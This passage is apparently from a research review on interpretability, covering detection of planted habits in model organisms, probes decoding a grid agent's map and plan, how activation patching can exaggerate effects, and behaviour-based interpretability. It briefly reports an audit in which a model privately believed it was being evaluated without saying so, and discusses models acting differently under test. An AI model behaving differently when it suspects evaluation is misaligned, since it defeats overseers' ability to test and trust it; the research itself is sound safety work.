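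How far success at finding a planted objective generalizes to other models depends on how closely that objective resembles one that a model acquires by itself. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way researchers plant a habit affects how easily others can find it. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models with about a billion parameters. The methods included training on example conversations, on documents that mentioned the habit, and on pairs of better and worse answers. They tuned the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often, because a more obvious habit would be easier to find.

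The researchers also passed the habits on to other models by training those models on the first models' answers. An investigator then used oracles to work out each habit from the models' activity on unrelated text:

| How the model acquired the habit | Correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over all methods | 41.1 |
| Direct training, with the habit worked into the model's original preference training | 10.8 |
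| Answers of a model trained on example conversations | 28.9 |
| Answers of a model trained on documents | 21.7 |
| Answers of a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6 |

The habits that researchers worked into the original training were among the hardest to find, and they are probably the closest to objectives that models acquire naturally. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained habits are easier to detect partly because the training data has an unnatural style, which a model trained on another model's ordinary answers doesn't pick up. They expect habits acquired even earlier in training to be harder still to detect. Their models were very small and the habits simple, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. But finding a habit in one model organism is clearly a poor guide to whether it can be found in another, even when the two behave alike.

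The study also complicates the advice to make model organisms more realistic by mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing greatly reduced the traces. When ordinary text made up half the data, their investigator's average grade never rose above the level for identifying the broad subject. In eight comparisons with oracles by Szablewski and colleagues, mixing made habits harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The studies mostly used different methods, which may explain some of the disagreement. Mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves in some of Minder and colleagues' models, most clearly in a Llama model, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of each habit about the same.

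### Decoding an agent's map and plan

Researchers can also test whether an agent's internal activity represents its task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* investigates this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The agent received a complete map of a grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. The researchers made 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no internal walls to a dense maze. They ran the agent ten times on each grid and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

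The agent chose a best move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

The agent sometimes pursued keys it did not need. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves in these grids, but 75 per cent of them took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

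Researchers trained a probe to find the agent's map by predicting what is in a square from the square's coordinates and some of the agent's activity. Before the agent began to reason, the probe was right about as many as 75.7 per cent of squares. A simpler probe that used only weighted sums was right about 39.1 per cent on grids of the same size. The better probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two squares from the actual goal.

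The researchers then checked whether the agent's moves made sense on the decoded map. Across grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were best on that map, slightly fewer than the roughly 87 per cent that were best on the real grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the decoded map. In these cases the agent may have been pursuing the goal sensibly but using an inaccurate map.

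Some of these matches would occur by chance. In a nearly open grid, two of the four possible moves usually lead towards the goal, so a map with random errors might make about half of the wrong moves look right. The decoded map did so for 88 per cent of wrong moves in grids with few walls. In the densest mazes only one move is best, so chance would account for perhaps a quarter, compared with the actual 37 per cent. The decoded map therefore seems to explain some of the mistakes, but much less clearly in mazes.

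A second decoder uses the agent's activity to predict its next ten moves all at once, so it can't base later predictions on earlier ones. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time after the agent had reasoned, compared with 41.5 per cent before. It was better at longer plans before the reasoning, when it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1 per cent of cases, but a decoder that had learned only that agents often repeat a move would also beat random guessing.

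The evidence that the agent uses this map is weak. The researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had worked, had no effect. The decoded map also contains no evaluation, because "goal" is only the label for the square the agent is instructed to reach. The decoded plan, like the Sokoban agent's, could be a set of commands.

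### Interventions that exaggerate

Some tests of whether a model uses a state exaggerate the state's effect. In *activation patching*, the method used on the grid agent, researchers copy activity from one run of a model into another. For example, they might copy the activity at one word of a negative film review into a run on a positive review, and measure how far the model's verdict shifts. Researchers often also train a procedure to find the part of the activity that matters most, such as a single direction. Copying only that part often has a larger effect than copying all the activity.

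Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers and the model's output is their sum. Switching to the other review raises the first number by 1 and doesn't change the second. Copying all the activity therefore raises the output by 1:

1 + 0 = 1

Now suppose researchers copy only the part of this change that lies along a direction halfway between the change itself and the direction that raises the output fastest. This raises the first number by about 0.854 and the second by about 0.354:

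0.854 + 0.354 ≈ 1.21

The extra effect comes from the second number, whose value in the patched run differs from its value in both original runs. Copying everything would not have changed it. A procedure trained to produce large effects will tend to find directions like this one, even if the network doesn't normally use them.

At 16,489 of 18,221 places tested in six small language models, copying activity along a direction trained in the usual way had a significantly larger effect than copying all the activity. At one verb in a film review, copying all the activity from another review shifted the model's verdict by 9 per cent of the full difference between the two reviews, while copying only along the learned direction shifted it by 86 per cent. This was largely due to the training target. Just before the output, where copying all the activity has exactly the full effect, directions trained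 for a large effect typically had between 1.6 and 3 times that effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same procedure to train directions to match the full effect instead, the result was typically within about 3 per cent of it.

A direction trained to redirect the grid agent might have worked in a single layer where ordinary patching failed. That would have been evidence that researchers could control the agent from that layer, but not that the agent normally used the layer to find the goal. This objection applies less to the preference vector, because Gilg and colleagues trained their probe to predict Gemma's preferences, not to have a large effect on its choices. But they chose how strongly to add the vector, so their near-complete control of Gemma's choices needn't reflect how much the vector usually contributes.

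### Whether researchers should start with behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers can't identify beliefs, desires or intentions by examining a network's internals alone, and that they also need to observe what the system does in many different situations.

Believing something differs from merely accepting it for some purpose. A lawyer, for example, may treat a client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Either state would guide what the lawyer does and fit with the lawyer's other assumptions, so a state that a probe finds in a model might be belief or acceptance. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Telling them apart therefore requires changing the evidence and the stakes and checking whether the state changes.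 A language model might similarly treat an outcome as good only while it plays a certain character.

Cappelen and Dever take from Schroeder a list of what a system typically does when it wants something. It acts to bring the outcome about, takes pleasure when it seems to happen, believes it is good, and notices information that bears on it. On their account, a system has a desire if it does enough of these things. Finding one internal state that represents an outcome as good would then be only part of the evidence that the system wants it.

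Friedman and Duede give an example from biology in which observing behaviour led researchers to a mechanism. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and researchers had studied them by applying wide electrical signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, researchers realised that prey produces narrow signals and that wide ones are mainly used for communication. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models in a similar way, by varying the prompts, the tools a model can use and how much of the conversation it can see.

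This is good advice for interpreting an internal state, but a capable model with the wrong objective might still behave well because doing so serves that objective. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it, and they supported these findings with other methods. More behavioural tests might not have helped if the model had recognised those as tests too. Friedman and Duede accept that behavioural studies have to allow for such strategies, and they don't want researchers to give up on internals.

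The two approaches can also be combined. Gilg and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while changing the character it was playing, which is the kind of variation Friedman and Duede ask for. Friedman and Duede's argument is strongest for predicting what a model will do, and weaker for determining whether a goal state is an evaluation or a command, since behaviour may not reveal the difference.

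Reading internals is becoming more important because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team is making progress with tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some monitoring on them. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misaligned behaviour.

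### What a finding of misrepresentation would require

To show that a model's learned objective misrepresents value, researchers would first need to identify the relevant internal state using more than one method, and the methods should have different weaknesses. If an oracle and a probe agree, it is less likely that the oracle's answer is fabricated or that the probe computed the result itself rather than reading it from the model. Agreement between two probes trained on the same labels would be much weaker evidence.

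The state would also have to drive the model's choices, and the critic's estimates in CoinRun apparently didn't. Intervening on the state is more convincing evidence that it does if the effect is no larger than the effect of copying all the activity at the same place.

A standard independent of the state itself would have to determine what the state is about. This requirement is needed to rule out a mere command, since more than one method could find a command and it would also drive choices.

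Finally, the mismatch should persist in situations that differ from the training data, such as mazes where the cheese has moved. One strange choice might be noise, but consistently choosing the empty corner would be evidence of a stable objective.

The grid agent may have made two different mistakes, about where the goal square was and about whether a useless key was worth fetching. Only the mistake about the key would concern value:

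| Requirement | Location of the goal square | Worth of the key |
|---|---|---|
| More than one method identifies the state | not met: only trained probes read it, and the simpler one does badly | not met: the study did not look for such a state |
| The state drives choice | uncertain: many moves fit the map, but patching one layer did nothing | not tested |
| There is an independent standard | met: the real grid | partly met: the key has no use in this task, but the state might be about what usually helps in games |
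| The mismatch persists off the training data | uncertain: the map is inaccurate on new grids, but the probe may be at fault | partly met: the agent still goes for useless keys, but the model's training data may have included similar games |

The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that the agent sometimes acts on a false picture of the grid, but it doesn't establish that the agent misrepresents the value of anything. To find out whether it overrates keys, researchers could look for internal activity that distinguishes useful objects from useless ones in other tasks, and check whether that activity is high for a key when there is no door. They could then copy the activity from a run in which the key is useful into a run in which it isn't, and see whether the agent goes for the key more often. They could also ask the agent which objects would be useful to another player with a different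 task, since an evaluation of keys as useful might affect its answer, whereas a command to fetch keys wouldn't by itself.
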